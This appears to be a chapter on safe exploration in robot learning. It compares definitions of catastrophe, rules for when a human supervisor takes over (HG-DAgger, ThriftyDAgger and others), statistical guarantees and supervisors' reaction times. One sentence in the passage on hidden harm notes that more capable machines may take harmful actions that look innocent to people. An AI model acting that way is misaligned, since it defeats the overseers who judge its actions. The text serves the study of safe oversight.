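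A probability limit for each episode can still allow a lot of harm over a training run. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury per episode, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 episodes is about 63%. To keep it at 1%, the limit per episode would have to be about one in 100,000. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) account for this by basing their goal on the product of each step's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which is the probability of avoiding it throughout the run. If 999 steps are safe and one is certain to end in catastrophe, the average probability is 0.999 but the product is zero.

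Designers can also penalize a disaster too lightly without noticing. Some planning software rates each possible future by its distance from the goal and treats that distance as the same in both directions, so restoring a broken glass counts as no harder than breaking it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that such a planner adds a penalty of at most three times its planning horizon for an irreversible outcome, however long the episode is. The planner may then choose a quick route along the table's edge over a slower route across the middle. With a distance that takes direction into account, the penalty for breaking the glass is the length of the whole episode.

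### Being able to go back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts with the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. At first, the pilot stays low enough that the helicopter will land safely if switched off. Many exploration algorithms lack this caution because their guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails where safety matters, since a crashed helicopter can't take off again.

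Their definition uses a home state s₀, a time T at which somebody recalls the robot, and a safety level δ. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

E[ P(the robot reaches s₀ from S_T by following πᵣ) ] ≥ δ

S_T is the robot's state when it is recalled. The average covers both where the robot might be and its uncertainty about how the world works. The same return policy must work in every world the robot considers possible. If the robot doesn't know which of two exits leads home, having a way back does not make its position safe.

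Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states, because the danger can depend on how often the robot visits them. If the arm has a 1% chance of dropping the glass each time it crosses a gap between two tables, one crossing may be acceptable. After 500 crossings through the same states, the glass would almost certainly be broken.

Whether a robot can return to its home state depends on how the designer defines that state. If the definition includes an unmarked tabletop, a scratch makes return impossible, but if it includes only the arm's position, the robot can injure someone's hand and still return. It also depends on whether human help is allowed. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that can ask a person to bring it back from an irreversible state. If someone replaces the glass after each accident, breaking a glass counts as reversible,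 even though the arm breaks just as many glasses.

Ray and colleagues object that this definition rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A kitchen robot can't crack an egg or slice bread if it must be able to undo everything. They still accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots, and it suits a helicopter, which should always be able to land, better than a robot whose job is to change things. The designer can allow the robot to crack the egg by leaving the egg out of the home state, but the robot is then free to destroy anything left out.

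Accounting for the size of the harm is also difficult. A simple measure of reversibility gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so once the arm has scratched the table, dropping the glass adds no further penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead measures how much harder all the other states have become to reach, on average, compared with a baseline. Breaking the glass makes every state with an intact glass unreachable, so it can receive a larger penalty than a scratch. But the measure gives no special weight to harm to people, and it might penalize an injured hand less than a broken glass.

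### The glass under the four definitions

The table below applies the costs from the earlier example to each type of harm separately. Its entries apply when the home state includes the table and the glass but not the person, and nobody supplies a new glass.

| Definition | Scratched table | Broken glass | Injured hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable action | Usually tolerable | Depends on the supervisor | Never acceptable |
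| Unsafe state | Depends on the label or threshold | Unsafe if labelled, and too late once the glass is falling | Unsafe, and too late once the arm can't stop |
| Expected cost of at most 5 | Up to five per episode | Up to one in 4 episodes | Up to one in 200 episodes |
| Ability to return | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Acceptable if the arm can still get home |

The definitions differ most on the hand injury. The supervisor would never accept it, the cost limit allows it at a certain rate, and the return condition may not count it as unsafe. The return condition never allows the scratch on the table, but the supervisor may ignore it. A careful designer could remove some of these differences by choosing different numbers and a different home state, but that choice would rest on the designer's existing belief that hands matter more than tables, which doesn't come from the mathematics.

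For a robot near people, the best starting point is the supervisor's list of unacceptable outcomes. Reasoning backward from those outcomes can show when it becomes too late to prevent them, and a limit on their probability over the whole training run can set how much risk is acceptable. Reversibility is most useful when nobody yet knows what an action will do.

### The judge of what is catastrophic

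This approach relies heavily on the person's judgement. In one theoretical model of learning with catastrophes, that judgement comes from an *oracle* that reviews a record of everything the robot observed and did during an episode and decides whether the episode was catastrophic. An episode counts as catastrophic only if the robot made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones it could reasonably be expected to handle. If someone bumps the table and a glass falls and breaks, the episode isn't catastrophic, because the arm didn't make a bad decision. Without the first condition, no policy could be safe, because a glass can always break regardless of what the arm does.

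This oracle never takes over, unlike the human oracle in the drone study. It can judge imaginary episodes before the robot has moved, but the robot has no time to consult it during a real episode. Training can therefore begin with a search for situations in which the current policy would do something catastrophic. Each one goes into the training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. There are far too many possible situations to check them all, so in practice a second program would have to look for the dangerous ones, and it might miss some.

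The model has two versions, which correspond to the two kinds of safety in robot learning. In the online version, the robot learns while it acts in the real world, and a single catastrophe at any point means failure. Performance is measured by the probability of such a failure and the reward earned if there is none. In the batch version, the robot first goes through a set of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its behaviour afterwards counts. For example, a robot arm that broke glasses only during practice would fail the online version but pass the batch version. The batch version suits training in a simulator, but for a real arm beside a person, only the online version covers the harm done during training.

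Unlike an oracle, a real supervisor may judge the same event differently on different days. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a child in the room who makes broken glass more dangerous. *AnySafe* (2025) allows for such changes by letting the user specify, with an image, what counts as failure while the robot is running. If the circumstances haven't changed, the inconsistency is an error. Researchers could detect such errors by showing supervisors the same recordings twice, in a different order, and comparing the two sets of answers with each other and with a second person's.

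Hidden harm is harder to deal with, because even consistent supervisors can all miss it. The failure labels in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) mark only visible hazards. A glass with a hairline crack looks intact on camera, and a grip that bruises a finger may look the same as a gentle one. Force sensors and inspections after each session would catch some of these cases. More capable machines may take harmful actions that look innocent to a person, so for them the theoretical model requires a judge made up of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the machine.

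Plaut and colleagues allow for a supervisor who makes mistakes, but they measure the robot's success against that supervisor's performance. If the supervisor regularly overlooks cracked glasses, a robot that does as well as the supervisor may overlook them too.

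## Rules for when the person should take over

A supervisor who knows what to prevent still has to decide, moment by moment, whether to leave the robot in control. A *gating rule* makes that decision. Let g be 1 when the person is in control and 0 when the robot is. The action that reaches the motors is then

a = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (robot's action)

In a *human-gated* system, the supervisor sets g by taking or releasing the controls. In a *robot-gated* system, software computes g from a warning signal and calls the supervisor when the signal gets too high. In the general version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss sets g at every step. Kelly and colleagues argue that this random switching makes the controls feel sluggish to the person, who then overcorrects, much as pilots sometimes make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

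### The permitted set

Their own method, HG-DAgger, leaves the decision to the person. The *permitted set*, P, contains the states in which the supervisor is willing to leave the robot in control, and the rule is

g(x) = 1 if the state x lies outside P, and 0 if it lies inside

The policy drives until the supervisor sees that the robot has left P. The supervisor then takes over, steers the robot back to safety and keeps sole control until they choose to return it. Only the commands the supervisor gives while in control are added to the training data.

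P, the set of states in which the robot may keep control, exists only in the supervisor's judgement. To prevent harm, its boundary has to fall well before the point where harm becomes unavoidable, leaving enough time for the supervisor to react and enough distance for the robot to brake. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

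### Estimating the permitted set from takeovers

Software can learn roughly where the boundary of P lies by recording how uncertain the policy was each time the person stepped in. The policy in HG-DAgger is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same task. Where training data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where data are scarce they tend to diverge. *Doubt* measures how far apart they are:

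d = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the networks' outputs for each command. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05.

The software logs the doubt at every takeover, and after training it averages the last quarter of the log to get a threshold τ. Suppose a supervisor took over eight times, at doubts of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. The last two average 0.06, so τ is 0.06 and the estimated permitted set contains every state with a doubt at or below that. Kelly and colleagues use the late takeovers because late policies most resemble the finished one. Averaging all eight would nearly double the threshold, to about 0.11, and let the robot drive in states with more doubt.

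Because the boundary is an average, the estimated set includes a state in which the person took over, the last takeover in the example, at a doubt of 0.05. Using the smallest logged doubt as the boundary would be more cautious, but a single nervous takeover could then prevent the robot from driving on most of the road.

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in 2018 on a simulated two-lane road, where the car had to weave between parked cars. The finished policy drove alone, starting either inside or outside the estimated permitted set. When it started inside, it collided about once every 1,650 metres, compared with once every 130 metres when it started outside, and it left the road about 20 times less often per metre. Doubt was clearly a useful warning for that policy on that road. But the person alone decided when to take over during training, without using the threshold, so these figures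 measure deployment safety.

The test on a real car was much smaller, with each method's policy driving roughly a kilometre. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and six departures. At the 95% confidence level, one kilometre without a collision can't rule out a rate of three collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further testing.

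The obstacles in that test were virtual. A driver who could see them taught the policy through an extra steering wheel and pedals, taking over by turning the wheel and handing back control with a button. A separate safety driver monitored the real car throughout, and the researchers had to stop the run when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area. Because different people did the teaching and the safety monitoring, the experiment provides little evidence about whether one person could do both at once.

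### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Human gating requires someone to watch all the time. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested in a car-racing simulator, was an early attempt to let software decide instead. It counts a state as unsafe if the robot's action would differ too much from the expert's:

g = 1 if ‖robot's action − expert's action‖² > τ

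To avoid asking the expert at every step, a second network learns to predict from the camera image whether the difference will exceed τ. Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the first training examples exceeded it.

A policy trained only to copy the expert drove poorly alone but perfectly on the test tracks when the second network could hand control to the expert. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. This expert was a program that had access to the exact position of every car and could take over instantly. A human driver would need at least a second's warning, and Zhang and Cho got similar results with a version that predicted disagreement a second ahead.

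Their measure of disagreement covers only steering. If the policy heads straight for a stopped lorry and the expert would also have steered straight while braking hard, the difference is zero and the state counts as safe. Including the brake would fix this example, but the same difference could still be trivial in one place and disastrous in another. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a robot gripper can deviate a long way from the expert's path in open space, but hardly at all while it closes on an object. Any single threshold will be too strict in open space or too lax near the object.

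### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

One response is to demand more caution where the robot has less experience. Under the rule that Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, proposed, the robot acts only if it passes two tests:

‖average robot action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ  and  variance of the robot's action ≤ χ

The second test limits the learner's doubt. Menda and colleagues justify it by assuming that experts stay away from danger, so their recordings contain few states close to failure. A state unlike any in the recordings is then more likely to be close to failure.

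On a simulated pendulum that the robot had to balance upright, the doubt test kept the robot close to states it had data for, while the disagreement test let it act in scattered regions where robot and expert happened to agree, some of them dangerous. On a simulated running robot, the doubt test also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training. That task has no unsafe states, so the comparison used the performance score as a proxy for safety.

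The assumption fails in both directions, as the landing drone shows. Every demonstration ends with the last metre above the pad, so the networks have plenty of data there and their doubt is low, but that metre leaves the least room for error. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the expert must often pass through "bottleneck" states close to danger. Conversely, a drone hovering 50 metres above an empty field it has never seen may have very high doubt but be in no danger. A rule based on doubt alone would leave the drone in control just above the pad and call the supervisor when the drone was over the field.

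*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both errors in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned sharply to the right, the supervisor thought a takeover was necessary, but the doubt signal gave no warning. On a curve that the policy could already handle, doubt rose above the threshold and triggered a needless request. These two moments were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

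Doubt can also be high because there are several good ways to act. If half the networks would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their answers vary widely even after thousands of demonstrations. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) avoids mistaking such a choice for missing data by measuring novelty directly, as the distance from the current state to the K-th nearest state in the expert's data. However, a state near the expert's data can still be close to a crash.

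### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

ThriftyDAgger handles the familiar but risky state by adding a separate estimate of risk. The robot asks for a takeover if

novelty(s) > δ  or  risk(s, a) > β

Novelty is again the variance across an ensemble. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, discounted by how long the goal takes to reach. A second network learns Q from successful and unsuccessful experience.

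This is the risk of not finishing the task, not the risk of harm. A robot that has stopped harmlessly scores as risky, while one that is certain to succeed scores as safe even if it will brush past someone's face on the way. Discounting also inflates the risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that is sure to succeed in 100 steps has a Q of only 0.37 and so a risk of 0.63. For the criterion to measure safety, a designer would have to replace the probability of success with the probability of avoiding the outcomes the supervisor considers unacceptable.

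The supervisor sets δ and β indirectly by stating a budget, such as requests at 1% of steps. The software then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to thread a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Together, these come to almost twice the stated budget.

A budget for help requests is easy to set, but it doesn't depend on how much danger the robot faces. If the robot meets three separate dangers in every 100 steps and may ask for help only once, it gives no warning of at least two of them. Even after the policy becomes competent, some states still rank in the top 1%, so the robot keeps asking about them.

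Hoque and colleagues compared the rules on the ring task, with a person operating the robot from a keyboard. They included *LazyDAgger* (2021), a variant of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The counts of takeovers and human actions are averages per successful training episode.

| Rule | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
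| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it collected more than twice as many human actions per successful episode as any other rule, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than better timing. Success fell to 49 of 100 when either the risk criterion or the novelty criterion was removed. This suggests that the two criteria detect different problems, although the version without the risk criterion also collected far fewer human actions.

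On a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, too few attempts to tell which is better. None of these comparisons measures damage, so they show how well robots learn under each rule but not which rule best prevents damage.

The case for robot gating is stronger when one person supervises several robots. In one study, 10 participants each used both ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger to supervise three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required participants to watch all three robots and choose when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, participants also played a card-matching game between requests.

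### Giving control back

If the same threshold governs both taking control and returning it, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the threshold is 0.06 and the doubt over four steps is 0.061, 0.059, 0.062 and 0.058. The person gets control, loses it, gets it again and loses it again. At the landing drone's 10.5 actions a second, this takes less than half a second, so the person can't do anything useful. Kelly and colleagues add that two controllers which are each stable alone can become unstable when control switches between them.

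Separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back can prevent repeated takeovers. If the person takes over at a doubt of 0.06 and the robot gets control back only below 0.03, readings that hover around 0.06 cause one takeover instead of several. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds a *hysteresis band*. A household thermostat has the same kind of gap if it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off only at 20. *LazyDAgger* added this band to SafeDAgger's rule and needed far fewer switches.

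Once the person is steering, the software can also measure the difference between their command and the one the robot would have given, instead of predicting it. ThriftyDAgger returns control to the robot only when that difference is below its average and the estimated risk is below the median of past states, a much stricter standard than the one for starting a takeover. Its takeovers on the ring task averaged about 50 actions, compared with about 5 for SafeDAgger.

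Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L the time lost in each switch and I the number of actions per takeover. If each switch costs the equivalent of 10 actions, four takeovers of 5 actions each cost 60, while a single takeover of 20 actions costs 30. The person gives the same number of commands in both cases. A very wide band has its own cost, because the person goes on steering through states the robot could have handled and the robot gets less practice in them.

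### Learning from past takeovers and watching progress

A system can learn when to ask for help from the human takeovers themselves, instead of relying on a guess about which signal matches human judgement. AIM, a method by Cai and colleagues, starts with two human-gated episodes. A network then learns to score actions by how likely they are to provoke a takeover. The expert's action in a state scores −1, and the robot's action scores +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. A further learning step passes high scores back to the states that lead up to the error, so the robot can ask for help before it goes wrong. It asks when the score exceeds the threshold for the top 5% of past scores.

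In a driving simulator, policies trained with AIM succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. AIM's success rate fell to 57% when it did not pass scores back. The expert was a trained network that Cai and colleagues assumed to act correctly. The scores might be less reliable with real people, who take over inconsistently.

The comparison with HG-DAgger also depends on how one counts effort. Each method had 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Under human gating the expert has to watch every step, so HG-DAgger got only 2,000 steps of practice. AIM got about 7,700 because nobody watched while the robot drove itself. That is efficient in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean about 5,800 steps in which nobody would notice a danger the gate had missed.

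Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, drop both doubt and disagreement and watch whether the task is getting done. A general-purpose model looks at the camera images and a written instruction, and estimates how complete the task is on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot hands over control in either of two cases:

- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its peak.
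- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend.

The first case covers a dropped object, and the second covers a robot that keeps missing its grasp. Once a takeover begins, the person controls the robot until the episode ends. The rule doesn't depend on the policy's inner workings, so Li and colleagues could use the same settings for eight tasks without retuning them as the policy changed.

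Each rule's score was its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs in which it triggered and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. *Reward-DAgger* reached at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. But more accurate settings made the rule trigger later. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, it triggered on average after 18% to 22% of the maximum episode length, and at 0.95, after 30% to 45%. This delay hardly matters for a stalled robot, but a falling drone would hit the ground before the rule triggered.

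On four tasks with a real arm, two rounds of training raised the average success rate from about 49% to 64%. ThriftyDAgger reached about 53% and often interrupted runs that were going well. Each task's rate comes from 20 runs, so the outcome of one run changes it by five points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule reacts only after signs of failure have appeared, which limits its use where the stakes are high. For example, when a glass slips, progress drops after the glass has left the gripper.

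### What a statistical guarantee covers

Several recent rules come with a guarantee, usually from a technique called *conformal prediction*. To set a threshold for a warning signal, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Record N successful runs.
2. Note the highest value the signal reached in each run.
3. Sort these values and set the threshold at number (N + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up.

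With 99 runs and α at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of crossing it, whatever the signal is and however it varies. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a limit of this kind on the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a similar limit to stop robots early when a run looks likely to fail.

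These guarantees limit needless takeovers but not missed dangers. If 100 new runs include 20 failures, the engineer can expect at most about 4 false alarms among the 80 successes. The guarantee would still hold if the signal missed all 20 failures.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reverses the guarantee, so that a warning will flag a chosen fraction of the policy's future errors. The system learns this warning from people who watch the robot and stop a run when it becomes unsafe, which is easier than steering. The warning can switch the robot into a backup mode. This guarantee is more useful for safety, but an alarm that was always on would also satisfy it, so it must come with evidence that false alarms are rare enough for people to work with.

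The amount of data is a harder limit. The threshold in step 3 exists only if α is at least 1/(N + 1). This also holds when the calibration runs are dangerous ones, so a standard threshold that misses at most one danger in 1,000 needs at least 999 recorded dangers. Nobody should collect that many catastrophes on a real robot.

All these guarantees also assume that the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones. During training the policy changes after every round, so the assumption fails when the supervisor most needs it to hold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operators' habits, worn hardware and drifting sensors as other things that can invalidate a threshold. Engineers can recalibrate after each round, but that takes fresh runs. Li and colleagues left three rival methods out of their tests on the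 real arm because calibration with 20 runs was too unstable.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat their own guarantee as an idealised reference for this reason. Their novelty threshold still saves many labels, needing up to 96% fewer than DAgger on simulated robots. But the expert labels the chosen states only after the episode ends, so the rule can't protect the robot during the episode.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, avoid a fixed threshold by adjusting the robot's uncertainty while it works. The robot surrounds its proposed action with an interval meant to contain the expert's action. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the interval's width q changes:

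q ← q + (γ/p) × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting an expert action at that step. With α at 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one expert action in ten falls outside. When the interval gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

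Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the expert suddenly changed the goal. The share of steps with expert help rose from about 20% to 60%, while under EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. The models in an ensemble are all trained on the old goal, so a change in the expert's goal doesn't make their predictions diverge. When the goal stayed the same, the two rules performed about equally well. The guarantee covers how often the interval contains the expert's action. It holds for any sequence of events, but only as a long-run average, so it could be met over 10,000 steps even if the robot crashed on a step where the interval missed the expert's action.

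### Missed dangers and needless takeovers

Every threshold trades missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose danger is developing at 10 of 1,000 moments, and a gate catches 9 of them while raising a false alarm at 5% of the 990 safe moments. The supervisor gets about 59 calls, of which 50 are needless. If a lower threshold catches all 10 dangers but doubles the false alarms, the supervisor gets about 109 calls, of which 99 are needless. The 50 extra interruptions prevent one accident, which is worthwhile if the accident is a drone crash but not if it is a missed grasp.

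In general, a takeover is worth its cost when

p × H > c

where p is the probability of harm without it, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of a needless takeover. If the harm is as bad as 1,000 needless takeovers, the person should step in whenever p exceeds 0.1%. For a true catastrophe the threshold should be lower still, and most calls will then be false alarms even if the gate works well.

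Doubt, disagreement, novelty and lack of progress are poor substitutes for p because none of them measures the probability of harm. ThriftyDAgger's risk is the closest to p in form, but it measures an outcome other than harm. A designer who sets the threshold by a budget or by a limit on false alarms also accepts some number of missed dangers, usually without knowing how many.

The human-gated rule lets a person weigh the harm directly. Robot gating can add a second check if the supervisor can still step in without being asked, as in the system of Zhao and colleagues. If the person misses 10% of dangers and the gate misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% escape both. The 2% figure holds only if the person watches as closely as they would without the gate, but robot gating is attractive mainly because it lets them watch less closely.

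## How supervisors behave and how fast they can react

Real supervisors take over out of impatience as well as alarm, often steer imperfectly, need a noticeable fraction of a second to react, and sometimes look away. The human oracle is an idealized supervisor who notices every danger and makes the right correction in time. How much harm real supervisors' limitations allow depends mostly on how fast the robot moves and how long the person has been watching.

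### What makes people take over

*Q-OIL* examined what prompts a takeover and found that participants tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. The eight participants, who already knew how to operate robots remotely, watched a simulated arm from two camera angles while it learned and took control with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

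The researchers also trained reference networks that could do the tasks well. These networks estimate a value V(s), which is higher the fewer steps the robot needs to finish from state s. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moments of takeover should have been worse than its actions elsewhere. By the reference estimate they were about equally good. The difference lay in the progress over the last k steps,

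V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

which tended to be low or negative before a takeover.

Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of takeovers. On data held back for testing, a rule that predicted a takeover whenever recent progress fell below a threshold found 61% of the moments when people intervened. But people intervened at 17.5% of the moments it flagged, about twice the 8.4% for random guessing at the rate at which participants intervened.

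The study can't show how people respond to danger, because nothing in the simulation could break and the instructions mentioned poor progress. In the same researchers' experiments with a single real arm, software kept commanded movements inside a safety box, and the supervisor took over when the robot seemed likely to fail, got stuck or stopped making progress.

Supervisors sometimes take over when nothing is dangerous, which matters for any method that treats takeovers as warnings. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, used the policy's uncertainty at each takeover to estimate the edge of the permitted set. Suppose a supervisor takes over 50 times in a session, 45 times because the arm is making no progress over an empty table and 5 times because it is heading for someone's hand. If software labels all 50 as dangerous, most of its examples of danger will show a harmless arm. It will also label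 as safe any near miss that the supervisor didn't notice. A second button for "dangerous", or a quick review of the recordings after the session, would separate the two kinds of takeover with little extra work.

Corrections are also hard to interpret. Participants' individual corrections were better than the robot's own action only somewhat more than half the time, and 30.1% of whole takeovers left the robot further from finishing than when the person took over. By the reference estimate, the average corrective action led to a route 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. People probably steer worse in takeovers partly because the robot is already in an awkward position when they start.

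However, none of these scores measures safety. If a person pulls the robot's arm back from someone's hand, the robot is further from its goal, so an excellent correction scores as a loss of progress.

### Working rules for supervisors

Researchers who train real robots have begun to write down when the operator should step in. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* sets out a full procedure:

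1. For the first three to five episodes, the operator takes over and completes the task.
2. When the robot first goes badly off course, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, the operator steps in during the next episode at the earliest point where the trouble starts.
4. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator completes a whole episode again.

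The procedure counts failures at the task and is meant to speed up learning. The researchers found that correcting every small mistake makes the policy too dependent on help. They also admit that operators can't follow the procedure strictly while the robot is running.

Letting a badly straying arm continue is tolerable here because the software limits where the gripper can go. The gripper had to stay within a space of about 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres when closing a bin lid, and one only 7 centimetres across at its narrowest when inserting a USB plug. An arm moving at 0.25 metres a second would cross those 7 centimetres in 0.28 seconds, probably before the operator could intervene. The limits don't restrict how the gripper rotates, and they can't protect a hand already inside the permitted space.

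Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when operators of HIL-SERL, the supervised training system, need to intervene. They describe three situations:

- The policy has settled on a poor solution, so the arm's movements shrink and it oscillates around one spot.
- The policy has misjudged the value of its actions and keeps moving away from the target.
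- The policy is exploring normally, but obstacles nearby could cause a collision or trap the robot.

They add a remaining risk that the robot gets stuck close to the target. Only the third situation clearly involves possible damage. The list comes from their experience with tasks in which the robot brings one held object to another, so it may not cover a robot that works around people. They wanted to automate these interventions, partly because operators get tired, respond inconsistently and are expensive.

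One construction study used something closer to a safety rule. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a window panel into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. The installer supervising it maintained a "safety–recoverability envelope", which resembles the permitted set but also requires that the robot still has a good chance of finishing within the episode. The installer watched for signs such as a narrowing gap, contact on one side only, unsteady suction, or repeated attempts to reinsert the panel.

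Jin and colleagues distinguish *safety takeovers*, which stop the panel from becoming deeply wedged, from *coverage interventions*, which deliberately expose the robot to rare difficulties under low-risk conditions. The installer uses the same override for both, so a record of the override alone would mix moments of high risk with moments the installer chose because the risk was low.

The installer also had to judge from the same camera images and position readings that the policy received. Human supervisors can often see what a robot's sensors miss, but without that benefit, the installer's remaining advantage was experience with how panels jam.

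These rules are sensible for teaching a robot, but when people are nearby, the supervisor's list of unacceptable outcomes has to override them. Otherwise, an operator told to let the robot make mistakes has to decide while a mistake is happening whether it is one they should stop.

### The time budget for a takeover

A takeover has four stages: the supervisor notices the danger, decides what to do and moves the control, and then the robot stops. During the first three stages, the robot carries on as before. If those stages take a total time t, and the robot travels at speed v and decelerates at a when braking, the stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a).

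Suppose an alert person with a hand on the control takes 0.4 seconds to notice a problem, 0.2 to decide and 0.2 to act, for a total response time of 0.8 seconds. The table uses a braking deceleration of two metres per second squared.

| Arm speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 20 cm | 1.6 cm | about 22 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 cm | 6.3 cm | about 46 cm |
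| 1 m/s | 80 cm | 25 cm | 105 cm |

At low speed, a robot arm covers nearly all of its stopping distance while the person is still responding. Doubling the braking power of the slowest arm would save less than a centimetre, while responding a tenth of a second faster would save 2.5 centimetres.

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a supervisor can still stop the arm within a distance d:

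v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 10 centimetres between the arm and someone's hand, the arm's speed limit is about 12 centimetres a second. If the supervisor is tired and takes 1.6 seconds to react, the limit drops to about 6 centimetres a second. A safe speed may therefore become too fast as the supervisor tires during a shift.

Software can also use up some of the time available to react. A system that accepts a new command ten times a second may add a delay of up to a tenth of a second. In the window study, the policy planned ten actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. When the installer took over, the software deleted the actions still waiting in the queue. If it had finished them first, an arm moving at one metre a second could have travelled up to another metre.

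The calculation assumes that the danger appears without warning. If an arm drifts slowly off course, the supervisor has several seconds to get ready, and someone who knows how the robot tends to behave may have a hand on the control before anything goes wrong.

### Blocking an action and seizing a moving robot

A *block* stops an action before the robot carries it out. If the arm stands still while the supervisor considers each proposed action, the 0.8-second delay slows the process but doesn't let the arm move any further. The supervisor only has to recognise an unacceptable action, not steer the robot.

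Approving every action is slow, though. For a robot that chooses ten actions a second, it would add eight seconds to every second of movement, so an hour of practice would take nine hours. Approving a full second of movement at once would reduce this to 1.8 hours, but the supervisor would have to predict how that whole second will turn out and could interrupt it only by taking over.

Blocking a command also requires something safe for the robot to do instead. An arm on a table can usually hold its position, but a car at speed or a drone in descent keeps moving when a supervisor blocks its next command. The designer therefore has to choose a substitute action, and a bad substitute can be worse than the action it replaces.

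In a *takeover*, the person starts from the robot's current speed and position, which may not match the position of their own controls. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reduces this mismatch with a control device whose joints continuously copy the robot arm's. The two-armed robot in *Q-OIL* has a similar arrangement. Because the device is already in the right pose when the operator takes hold, they spend less of the available time getting into position. They still have to stop or redirect a moving machine, which requires most of the skill when the robot is fast.

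### Teaching by hand, and the law on machines that learn

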